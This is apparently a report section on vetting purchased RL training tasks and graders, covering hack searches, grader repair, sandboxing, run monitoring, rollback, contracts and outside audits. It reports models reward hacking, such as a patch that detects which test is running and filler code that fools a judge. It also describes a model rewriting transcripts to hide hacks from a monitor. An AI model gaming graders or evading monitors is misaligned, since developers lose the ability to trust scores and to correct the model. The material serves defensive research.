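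An AI agent told to trick the graders, with up to an hour per task, scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders. Testing with damaged answers can therefore catch some errors that a clever attacker misses, and making those answers doesn't require a language model. A buyer can also add the empty answers that fooled many judges, such as a lone colon or the word "Solution", with almost no extra work.

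For judge models, Al Masoud and colleagues list agreement with human marks, consistency between repeated runs, and stability when the input changes slightly. An unrelated second judge also helps, mainly by showing people where to look. If the two judges agree on 970 of 1,000 attempts, a reviewer can read the other 30. This won't catch errors that both judges make, so the reviewer should also read some attempts on which they agreed.

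### Searching for hacks

A buyer can also test a grader by asking a strong model to get full marks without doing the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this with three frontier models on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks. The models couldn't see the graders' code, but they found ways to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had at least one exploit.

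These rates depend on the model used as the attacker. Rajan tested 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 22.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same instructions, did so for 57.8 percent on average over three runs, and for 35 of the 49 in at least one run. A supplier that claims to have red-teamed its tasks should therefore state which model it used and how many attempts it made.

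They also depend on what the models are shown and what counts as a hack. Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training wouldn't. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32 percent, and 31 percent of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. On a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. Rajan's first version reported 28.6 percent for the weaker attacker because it included three tasks that only the correct fix could pass. Some of the remaining patches may be valid alternative fixes. If a patch counts as a hack only when it behaves differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, the rates are 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

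Other patches were plainly cheats. One applied a special rule only when it detected that one of the two test functions was running.

Benchmarks still need this search even once people have repaired them. After OpenAI found that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro was broken, its maintainers put in 404 hours of engineering work and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits for 23. But models don't necessarily cheat whenever they can. In DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 9 of the 112 tasks were open to attack, yet the review confirmed as wrong only 12 of the 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted. Those models weren't being trained on the tasks, though, and training would reinforce any cheat a model found.

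Comparison with a reference fix also works on purchased example solutions. Rajan tested 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the public data used to train a coding model. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of all 873 to be wrong. One of these removed the HTTPS check from a login service. In a newer collection from Nvidia, the share judged wrong was 2.3 percent. No person labelled these cases, and the estimate for the older collection ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on which model reviewers have to agree.

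AI developers publish less about their own checks. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company checks environments before training for reward hacks and for prompts that don't match what the grader rewards. It found and fixed many faults this way before it trained Claude Mythos Preview, but some bad environments got through, and Anthropic hasn't measured what share it catches. The company separately looked for environments in which a model would gain by acquiring resources or influence, and found nothing of concern.

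### Repairing a grader

Finding a hack usually leads to a repair, which also needs testing because model-written tests often reject the correct fix. In Rajan's experiment, a judge model assessed whether each new test blocked the exploit it targeted. Of the tests the judge approved, 61 could be checked by running them, and the judge was right about only 31. In the clearest comparison, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

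The remedy is to run every new test on both the correct fix, which must pass, and the exploit, which must fail. Even then, the checking software can fail silently. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A developer should make such scripts stop with an error if any part of a patch doesn't apply, and count a check that didn't run as a failure.

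Zeng and colleagues automated the whole cycle. They first moved each grader into its own sandbox, where the agent can't edit it, and passed over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. The cycle then went like this:

1. An attacking model, which can read the grader's code, tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. A repairing model studies the exploit and changes the grader, the environment, or the list of files that pass to the grader.
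3. A reviewer rejects the change if it weakens a real check or alters what the task asks for.
4. The software replays known honest solutions, which must still pass.
5. A solver with no knowledge of the grader attempts the task again and must succeed.

If the change passes every check, the attacker then targets the repaired version. Zeng and colleagues used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs and stronger models for the final test. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench.

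| State of the grader | Attacks that worked, no help | Attacks that worked, with known exploits | Attacks that worked, with the grader's code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In its own sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the repair cycle | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader to a separate sandbox more than halved the success rate of ordinary attacks, but it made almost no difference to an attacker who had read the grader's code. In one bug-fixing task, the developer's software still copied the whole working directory into the new sandbox, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The fix was to copy only the file the agent was meant to change.

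The gap between 12.1 and 63.1 percent roughly measures how much secrecy protects the graders after the repairs. A leak from the supplier, or a copy of the tests that the supplier left in a container, could move a grader from the lower figure towards the higher one. A model in training may also work out a grader's rules without reading the code, because it makes thousands of attempts, which none of these attackers could do. A judge model confirmed the hacks, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

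Skipping the checks on repairs makes a grader stop more cheating, but partly by rejecting more honest work. In a simpler version, the repairing model saw up to 15 successful attacks and made one change. Without the checks, attackers who had the grader's code succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, and honest attempts passed only 83 percent of the time. With the checks, those attackers succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, and honest attempts passed 93.8 percent of the time.

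### How many tasks to inspect

If a share $q$ of the tasks is bad and an inspector reads $n$ tasks at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad task is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1 percent of tasks are bad, a sample of 100 will include at least one bad task 63 percent of the time. If one task in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 100 will include one about 1 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of including one requires about 30,000 tasks. In general, if a fraction $q$ of tasks is bad, a 95 percent chance of including one requires a sample of roughly $3/q$ tasks. Finding no bad tasks in a sample of 100 is therefore still consistent with up to 3 percent of the purchased tasks being bad.

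The formula assumes that bad tasks are scattered at random, but they often come from one person. Suppose 50 contractors wrote 20 tasks each, and all 20 from one of them are worthless. A random sample of 100 tasks will include none of that contractor's work about 12 percent of the time. Reading two tasks from every contractor also takes 100 readings but always includes two of the worthless ones, which is a practical reason to ask who wrote each task.

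A more serious problem is that the inspector may read a bad task and not notice. If the inspector recognises a flaw with probability $d$, the chance of finding one becomes

$$1-(1-qd)^n$$

If 1 percent of tasks are bad and $d = 0.5$, a sample of 100 now detects at least one bad task only 39 percent of the time. For a well-made backdoor, $d$ may be close to zero. The trigger might be an ordinary file path and the task might look like any other, so the inspector could read every purchased task and approve them all.

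Models have made it cheap to read more tasks. Rajan's weaker attacker cost $1.43 for 50 tasks. At that rate, attacking 30,000 tasks would cost about $860, plus the cost of running the tests. A person who spent 15 minutes on each would need 7,500 hours. A developer can therefore attack every task it buys, and the main limit becomes what the attacker can recognise. Human reviewers' time is better spent on tasks the model flagged, a random sample of those it didn't, and subjects where a subtle error would do the most harm.

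### Running the environment

A purchased container should start with no network connection and get one only if the task needs it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its research systems after a security incident involving the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for programs that run a model's code and for software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output. It designed its network so that breaking into one program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights, and it is building automated attacks to test the boundaries continuously.

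The rule about a single break-in matters for training because many containers need packages. A developer might block a container's internet access but still let it reach the developer's package server. If that server has a flaw and its own internet connection, code in the container could reach the internet through it. The server therefore needs a barrier around it too, or a store of approved packages and no internet connection.

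A developer can also delay adopting new releases. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about three hours at most, so a rule against installing anything less than a week old would have avoided them. The same rule would delay urgent security fixes, so the developer needs an exception for them.

A supplier's claim that an environment is closed needs testing, as the misconfigured hacking tests at Irregular showed. A direct test is to set up a server outside the network, then try to contact it from inside the container by name, by address and through the package server. The same test can try to reach neighbouring containers and the cloud provider's store of access keys. It should run again after every change, because opening one port for one task can break the environment's isolation.

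Least privilege means giving each part only the access it needs. The container doesn't need passwords for publishing software, and the program that writes scores doesn't need permission to change the training code. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company deployed a new classifier in its RL environments after incidents in third-party test environments. It resumed most of its RL but kept some high-risk environments paused until someone could review them by hand.

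The grader should also see as little as possible, usually only the finished work. Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to graders while training Mythos Preview, but only in computer use, office tasks and a few science environments, so a check on a few maths tasks would have missed the error. Redwood Research also lists an earlier case with Opus 4, which involved a miscommunication.

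To test whether a model's reasoning reaches the grader, a developer can put a unique string of characters in the reasoning of a dummy attempt, then search for the string in everything the grader receives. The developer needs to do this for every type of environment, and again whenever the training software changes.

### Watching the run

A rising score is weak evidence that training is going well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes small simulations in which the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct answers fell. The training record didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones the grader had accepted, so it couldn't be used to detect the decline. Audits supplied the missing information, and hacks became rarer as the audits covered more of them.

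A developer with several suppliers needs to plot two curves for each one, showing the grader's score and the result of an independent check on a sample. If the score on one supplier's spreadsheet tasks jumps from 30 to 70 percent overnight while the independent check stays at 30, the model has probably found a loophole. If that supplier provided 2 percent of the tasks, the jump would raise the average in a combined chart by less than one point, which would be easy to miss.

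*Gaia2* reports that when its grader was used for RL, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. The agent filled its answers with strings that looked like increasingly complicated code, which misled the judge model into passing them. Adding a general check on the style of the answer stopped the hack in later experiments.

Reviewers should concentrate on attempts that scored well, because a cheat that fails has little effect on training. Suppose 3 percent of attempts pass and one in six of those is a cheat. A random sample of 20 attempts would include a successful cheat about 10 percent of the time, but a sample of 20 passing attempts would include one 97 percent of the time.

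Such reading can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task it can usually complete, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and removed the reward hacks. METR was evaluating a finished model, so the hacks distorted only the estimate.

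People can't read every attempt, so developers use models to read them. In earlier work on monitoring, OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a stronger programmer. Anthropic tested a main component of its RL monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90 percent of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe issues.

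The monitor didn't reliably catch a model that did only the part of a task that would be graded, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a judge accepted it. These misses matter to anyone who buys graders, because both behaviors are likely results of a poor rubric or a weak judge. When Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts once to hide its hacks, detection fell, but every hack still counted as severe. After up to ten rounds with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40 percent dropped below that level. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

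If the monitor's verdict lowered the reward, the model could learn to avoid the monitor and keep using the hack. Anthropic says it instead fixes the wrong reward or the flaw in the environment, which it can't always do with a supplier's product.

Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that its newer system uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitors. The system looks mainly for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. It wouldn't necessarily flag a grader that rewards bad spreadsheets.

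### Finding the cause and going back

When a model has learned an unwanted behaviour, the developer first has to find out which supplier's tasks caused it. Methods for tracing behaviour to individual attempts at a task are still unreliable, so the most convincing test is to train again without one supplier's tasks and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Retraining without one supplier at a time could take 16 runs if there are 16 suppliers. Training without half of them, then without half of the remaining suspects, and so on would take only four, but this shortcut can fail. Sanderson and colleagues' strongest backdoor needed poison in both the example solutions and the preference data. If two suppliers were responsible and the developer put them in different halves, a model trained on either half would look clean. Removing one supplier at a time would expose that combination, but would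 miss two suppliers that had each taught the habit independently. Running the tests on smaller models takes less compute, but the habit may not appear in them.

Rolling back means restoring a copy of the weights saved before the model trained on the bad tasks, then continuing training without those tasks. The developer also loses what the model has learned from good tasks since then, so it helps to save copies often and to introduce each new supplier on a known date. If a supplier's tasks were included from the first day of RL, no copy saved during that stage is clean.

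Rolling back the weights may not be enough, because developers sometimes train on text from earlier models, as Anthropic did early in Mythos Preview's training. If the affected model has already written example solutions or supplied attempts for a new reward model, its mistakes can return after the rollback. The developer therefore needs a record of where that text was used.

### Which checks help against which supplier

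The ratings in this table are judgements, not measured catch rates. They apply if the developer carries out each check competently and doesn't tell the supplier which tasks it will sample.

| Check | Careless | Compromised by an outsider | Conflicting interests | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and hashes | Stops unannounced changes | Strong if the break-in came after approval | Stops quiet changes to delivered files | Weak: the original may be bad |
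| Signatures | Weak: errors get signed too | Good unless the attacker has the key | Weak | Weak |
| Bill of materials | Finds outdated parts | Speeds up the search after an attack | Relies on honest entries | Relies on honest entries |
| Blind solves and known answers | Strong | Good for broad changes, weak for triggers | Good against padded or faulty work | Weak against triggers |
| Search for hacks by a strong model | Strong | Finds general loopholes | Good | May miss a planted flaw |
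| Second, unrelated judge | Good | Good if the other judge is unaffected | Good against self-preference | Partial: both may miss the flaw |
| Random inspection | Good for common faults | Weak for rare changes | Good for common faults | Weak |
| Closed network and least privilege | Limits accidents | Strong against theft and spread | Limits what the supplier can collect | Limits theft, not bad scores |
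| Grader in its own sandbox | Strong against edited tests | No help if the grader is bad | No help if the grader is biased | No help if the grader is bad |
| Scores and audits for each supplier | Strong | Good if the audit covers the change | Good | Weak without the trigger |
| Retraining without the supplier | Finds the source of a known fault | Same | Same | Same, once someone has found the behaviour |
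| Rollback | Removes the fault if a clean copy exists | Same | Restores the model, not leaked secrets | Same, once someone has found the behaviour |

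## Contracts, standards and outside audits

Several checks on graders and environments work only with the supplier's help. A developer can't rebuild a package without its source code, and it can't read two tasks from every contractor without knowing who wrote each one. If the owner of a hosted judge doesn't record its updates, nobody can later tell which version gave each score. A contract can require a supplier to provide source code, authorship records and update records. Standards and laws can require them more widely, and an outside auditor can check a developer's claims about its training.

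### What a contract can secure

Buyers often start by asking the supplier to describe its own precautions in a security questionnaire. They may also ask for a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both mostly cover controls such as restricted access and encryption, which do little against poisoned data or backdoors. A certificate is reasonable evidence that strangers can't easily open the supplier's files, but the certifier doesn't run the supplier's tests, so the certificate is no evidence that those tests reject broken code.

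The Atlantic Council advises companies to "Know Your Supplier", which includes making sure that everyone else in the chain has suitable practices for both AI risks and ordinary ones. A company buying tasks could usefully ask the supplier who wrote them, which models the writers used, how many tasks failed the supplier's own checks, and which outside software can read the rubrics. Asking the last question would probably have revealed LiteLLM at Mercor, but not the compromised scanner behind it.

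At $1,000 each, 1,000 tasks cost $1 million. Exclusivity, at four to five times the ordinary price, would add $3 million to $4 million. It keeps the tasks away from rivals, but it also means no other customer will find their flaws. If eight developers use the same set and one discovers that a grader accepts empty files, the supplier can fix it for all eight. A developer may do better to buy a shorter period of exclusivity and spend the savings on checks, particularly since tasks lose value as models improve.

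Incident clauses usually require notice when someone accesses the customer's own data or passwords. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that this is too narrow for AI testing, because the misconfigured environments at Irregular affected several customers at once. Under the contract it proposes, the evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test software, the network rules that actually applied and the safeguards on the model. The evaluator would have to warn a customer about any serious defect in a configuration used in its runs, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. The customer could also ask which of its past runs had used the faulty configuration.

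The commentary is about evaluations, but the last of these rights would be even more useful in training. Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 March to 30 April with a hosted judge. In June the judge's owner discovers that, from 3 to 9 April, a faulty instruction made the judge pass any answer that contained a table. If the owner can match its records to the developer's requests, the developer can return to the copy of the model saved on 2 April and repeat four weeks of training. If the developer learns only that the judge was faulty at some point in the spring, the last copy it can trust is the one from before the run.

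Suppliers may find such questions hard to answer if they haven't prepared for them. According to the commentary, logs expire, the people who ran a test often don't maintain the software, and somebody may have changed a setting without recording which jobs used it. The commentary predicts that suppliers will keep better records because of the contractual right. Smaller customers would gain most, because leading AI developers typically get such answers from their evaluators already.

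Compensation is a weaker protection. If a developer buys 500 tasks at $1,000 each and they prove worthless, a full refund returns $500,000. By Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 a task, the developer has also spent $1.2 million on computation, so the refund covers 29 percent of the direct cost and none of the cost of repairing the model. Few young suppliers could pay for a repeated training run, even if the contract required it. Terms that inform the developer of problems early are therefore probably more useful than terms about damages.

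### What developers disclose about vetting

Anthropic has published some details of its environment checks, and OpenAI has published some about its sandboxes. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, says in its proposal *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that developers already inspect their own training runs to various degrees, and gives Anthropic's "training monitoring" as an example.

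These disclosures describe the environments and the machines that run them. They include less about how developers choose suppliers or decide when to drop one. Evidence on those decisions comes mostly from industry sources, such as the reports of Chinese buyers blacklisting vendors, and from public disputes like the one over Scale AI.

A developer could disclose more without revealing to rivals what its next model is for. It could publish the share of its training tasks that came from outside, the share it rejected, and the number of graders it had to repair after training began. Over several years, these figures would show whether bought tasks were getting better.

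### What standards and laws require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The Commission says it is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Some of its general duties apply to purchased components, although its definitions, incident rules and evaluation rules don't mention graders, reward models or training environments.

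One such duty covers software that can access the weights of an unreleased model. The developer must explicitly authorise each program, recheck that authorisation at least every six months, and review the program's interfaces for weaknesses. A third-party training library falls under this rule because it changes the weights directly. A hosted grader does not, because it only receives the model's attempts and returns scores, even though those scores determine how the library changes the weights.

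The incident rules affect suppliers only after harm has occurred. If a model helps cause a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Later reports include a root cause analysis. If a supplier's grader had trained the model to leak passwords, the developer would need the supplier's records to write that analysis. A theft like the one at Mercor wouldn't have to be reported under these rules, because no developer's model caused it. Developers must also keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, so a contract that lets a supplier delete its logs after 90 days could leave large gaps in that documentation.

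The code is much stricter about evaluating models than about training them. It requires evaluations to be rigorous, and suggests that developers show this by inspecting outputs in detail, avoiding bias in human labels and letting others reproduce the results. A grader has to meet that standard when it scores a model in one of these evaluations, but not when it scores the model during training, where its mistakes would change the weights. Developers could apply the evaluation standard in both cases.

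American guidance comes closer to addressing the problem. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary NIST profile, recommends protecting reward models from tampering and storing them separately from the AI model and its data, presumably so that someone who breaks into one store can't alter everything. However, it uses "environment" to mean the computers on which developers build and train models, not a practice task for the model.

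The profile covers suppliers through general duties. A developer should tell third parties that provide software components what security it requires in AI development, and track where a model's components came from, including its training libraries. The profile gives both tasks medium priority. It also recommends documenting any part of the process that secure practices don't cover, and that documentation would be a sensible place to list a hosted judge.

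Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their profile covers only cybersecurity, so it excludes an honest supplier's wrong answer key, which may do more damage than a stolen file. The Atlantic Council, which cites May 2025 guidance on AI data security from the US National Security Agency and its partners, divides the data in the AI supply chain into seven components: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, APIs and software development kits. This list has a similar gap. A reward model fits under models and a hosted judge under APIs, but a copy of a website with 300 tasks and their scripts has no obvious place.

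### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research proposed in July 2026 that independent groups assess the later stages of training behind each leading model. These groups would examine copies of the model saved during training, the model's attempts at tasks, its training environments and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

Apollo Research is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A finished model could hide this if it judged well when to misbehave and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. Apollo Research thinks the signs may be visible partway through training and gone by the end, though it says it is very uncertain. A faulty purchased grader is a much more ordinary problem, but an inspector would find both in the same materials.

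The easiest assessment to arrange is a checkpoint test, in which outsiders test saved copies of the model without seeing any training data. They can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or query the copies through an API and follow up on odd answers. Either way they need the model's raw chain of thought, and a competitor with enough of that text could train its own model on it. Apollo Research proposes keeping the work on machines that the developer controls and limiting how much text can leave them. A developer that runs the outsiders' tests itself is running third-party code, as it does with a purchased container, so Apollo Research suggests having AI agents scan the code first.

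Checkpoint tests can show roughly when a habit began. If the model mentions graders in 2 percent of its attempts at step 4,000 and in 15 percent at step 4,500, the cause probably lies in those 500 steps. Finding it requires a data inspection, in which outsiders examine the example solutions, the environments and reward models, or the attempts.

For a first inspection, Apollo Research suggests picking two neighbouring copies of the model that behave very differently and sharing only the training data used between them. If the run drew on three of the developer's 16 suppliers between those copies, the inspectors would see nothing from the other 13. The inspectors could also practise on an old run, whose secrets matter less. Or they could send instructions for a judge model, which the developer would run on its own data before returning the scores and perhaps a few raw examples. This reveals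 the least, but the inspectors have to trust that the developer ran the judge on the real data, and the judge may make any of the mistakes already described.

A data inspection can also show whether a fault is local or general. If a single broken reward model taught the habit, the developer can repair or remove that model. If hundreds of environments each reward the habit slightly, dropping one supplier won't help. Apollo Research worries that a developer's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that the fault is local, because a local fault is easier to fix.

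In a process review, the developer shares a log of what it noticed during training and what it did about it. Suppose a model learns to cheat on purchased spreadsheet tasks. The developer could repair the grader and go back to an earlier copy of the model, or it could leave the grader alone and add examples of honest spreadsheet work. The second option is tempting when the supplier owns the grader and is slow to answer. Each such patch may be reasonable, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to stop showing the warning signs. Apollo Research expects developers to accept process reviews more easily than requests to share training data, because a redacted log reveals far less. It admits that nobody yet knows how much patching is too much.

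These assessments could run alongside training without delaying a release. Apollo Research intends to carry them out, so it has an interest in them becoming standard practice.

### Would outsiders find what developers miss?

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research thinks outsiders are most useful for finding problems that developers have less incentive to look for, such as scheming. Meinke doubts that catching broken reward models is a good reason to invite them in, even though catching one a few days early could save a developer a lot of money. Developers already want to find reward hacking that holds back their models, and they know their own systems far better than an outsider could.

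Jongwon Park supports the proposal but disagrees on this point. Park argues that developers search hard for hacks and find many, but members of a single team share blind spots that they can't remove by searching harder. Companies with strong security teams still pay outsiders to try to break in, and offer rewards to strangers who report flaws.

Meinke may be right that developers are better at this and still be wrong about the value of outside help. That value depends on how often the outsider and the developer miss the same flaws, which a comparison of their skill doesn't show. Suppose a set of tasks has 100 flaws, of which the developer's team finds 90 and an outsider working alone would find only 60. If the outsider's misses are unrelated to the team's, the outsider will find about six of the ten flaws that remain. If both tend to miss the same flaws, the outsider may find one or none.

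The evidence slightly favours Park. Rajan, an outsider, found exploits in SWE-bench Pro after its maintainers had repaired it. But the maintainers of a public benchmark don't have a leading developer's resources. Anthropic has admitted that bad environments got past its checks, which shows that there are problems left to find but doesn't show that an outsider would find them.

A small trial could help settle the matter. The developer's team and an outsider would each check the same 1,000 purchased tasks without comparing notes. Suppose the team finds 40 flaws, the outsider finds 25, and 20 of them are the same. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations, and here the estimate is

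$$\frac{40 \times 25}{20} = 50$$

Together the two searches have found 45 flaws, including five the team had missed, and an estimated five more remain. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so shared blind spots would make the estimate too low. If the trial used off-the-shelf tasks that rivals can already buy, the developer would give away almost nothing.

### How much an audit can establish

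*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, some internal information, staff statements about training | Differences between documents and practice |
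| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Faults in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Training data, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Compromised hardware suppliers; new methods of evasion |

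If a developer said that it tests every purchased grader, AAL-1 auditors would largely have to believe it. AAL-2 auditors could ask for the test records and repeat a sample of the tests. AAL-3 auditors could follow one supplier's tasks through a training run and check whether the developer really removed the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that even AAL-3 auditors may miss unknown problems in open-source code that the whole industry uses, so these auditors might well have overlooked the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

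Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. Their summary of the levels mentions inspecting training data only at AAL-4. Apollo Research's narrow inspections would give outsiders a little of that access much sooner.

An accurate audit can still mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public API well but leaves its training systems exposed. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, which for a hosted judge would be the day its owner replaces the model. Several of the paper's authors, including two at Apollo Research, work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit if companies bought more audits.

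### Is an auditor just another supplier?

Every auditor is one more company that can lose a developer's secrets, and an auditor with several clients holds secrets from all of them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that deep access could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence, since Irregular was an outside tester too.

The risk of secrets leaking through an outside audit depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm or the source of RL data. Limits on how much data an auditor can take out work well for bulk data. At 8 kilobytes each, the 9.2 million attempts from one pass of DeepSeek's maths run would fill about 74 gigabytes, and an auditor limited to 10 megabytes a day would need 20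 years to copy them. Such limits do little to protect short secrets, such as the name of the company that supplies a developer's coding tasks, which would tell an attacker which company to break into.

Developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on telling each auditor as little as possible to protect secrets of the second kind. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work, monitored laptops and dividing an audit among several firms. They also describe protected hardware that lets the developer and the auditor each keep their material private during a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such hardware, but so far only on small systems outside production.

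The objection is much weaker for risks to the model itself. A supplier's grader affects the weights, whereas an auditor with read-only access can't change a score, and the run continues if the auditor goes out of business. A carefully restricted auditor adds fairly little risk for a developer that already shares its plans with 16 suppliers, but more for one that builds everything itself.

The auditor shouldn't also sell environments, because it would then have a reason to find fault with its competitors' tasks and go easy on its own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep audits separate from consulting, avoid depending on one client for income, and receive the same fee whatever they conclude.

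### Building in-house or buying

A developer could avoid many of these arrangements by making its own tasks. Whether that saves money depends on how quickly its staff work. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and tasks sell for $1,000 each, the engineer has to produce 500 good tasks a year, or about two every working day, to match the supplier's price. If exclusive rights would cost four to five times as much, 100 to 125 tasks a year are enough, or roughly one every two working days. In-house work is therefore easiest to justify for tasks the developer wants to keep secret.

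Buying tasks is more flexible than making them in-house, because a developer can order 5,000 tasks this quarter and none the next but has to pay its own staff either way. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* repeats a rumour from the data industry that Anthropic's pause in some of its RL training in 2026 also affected its vendors. If that is true, the vendors bore part of the cost of the pause. A vendor that loses its main customer this way may be out of business when training resumes, and so unable to repair its graders.

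In-house graders have blind spots too. The people who write them often share the assumptions of the people who train the model. They may also use the company's earlier model as a judge, which can score outputs like its own too highly. Developers also make mistakes, such as exposing a model's reasoning to its graders. An established supplier has seen several customers' models try to cheat, and may recognise a trick that is new to any one customer. In-house tasks also still depend on outside software packages.

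A developer can buy the environment and the prompts but write the grader itself. This gives it control over the scores and lets it fix a loophole the same day. It doesn't stop every attack, since the poisoned maths prompts worked with a grader that nobody had tampered with. Writing the grader also requires staff who know the subject. A developer's engineers are well placed to judge code, but for the oil-tanker case the developer would have to hire maritime lawyers. It would then have to vet them itself, including checking whether they had copied the case from a former client's files.
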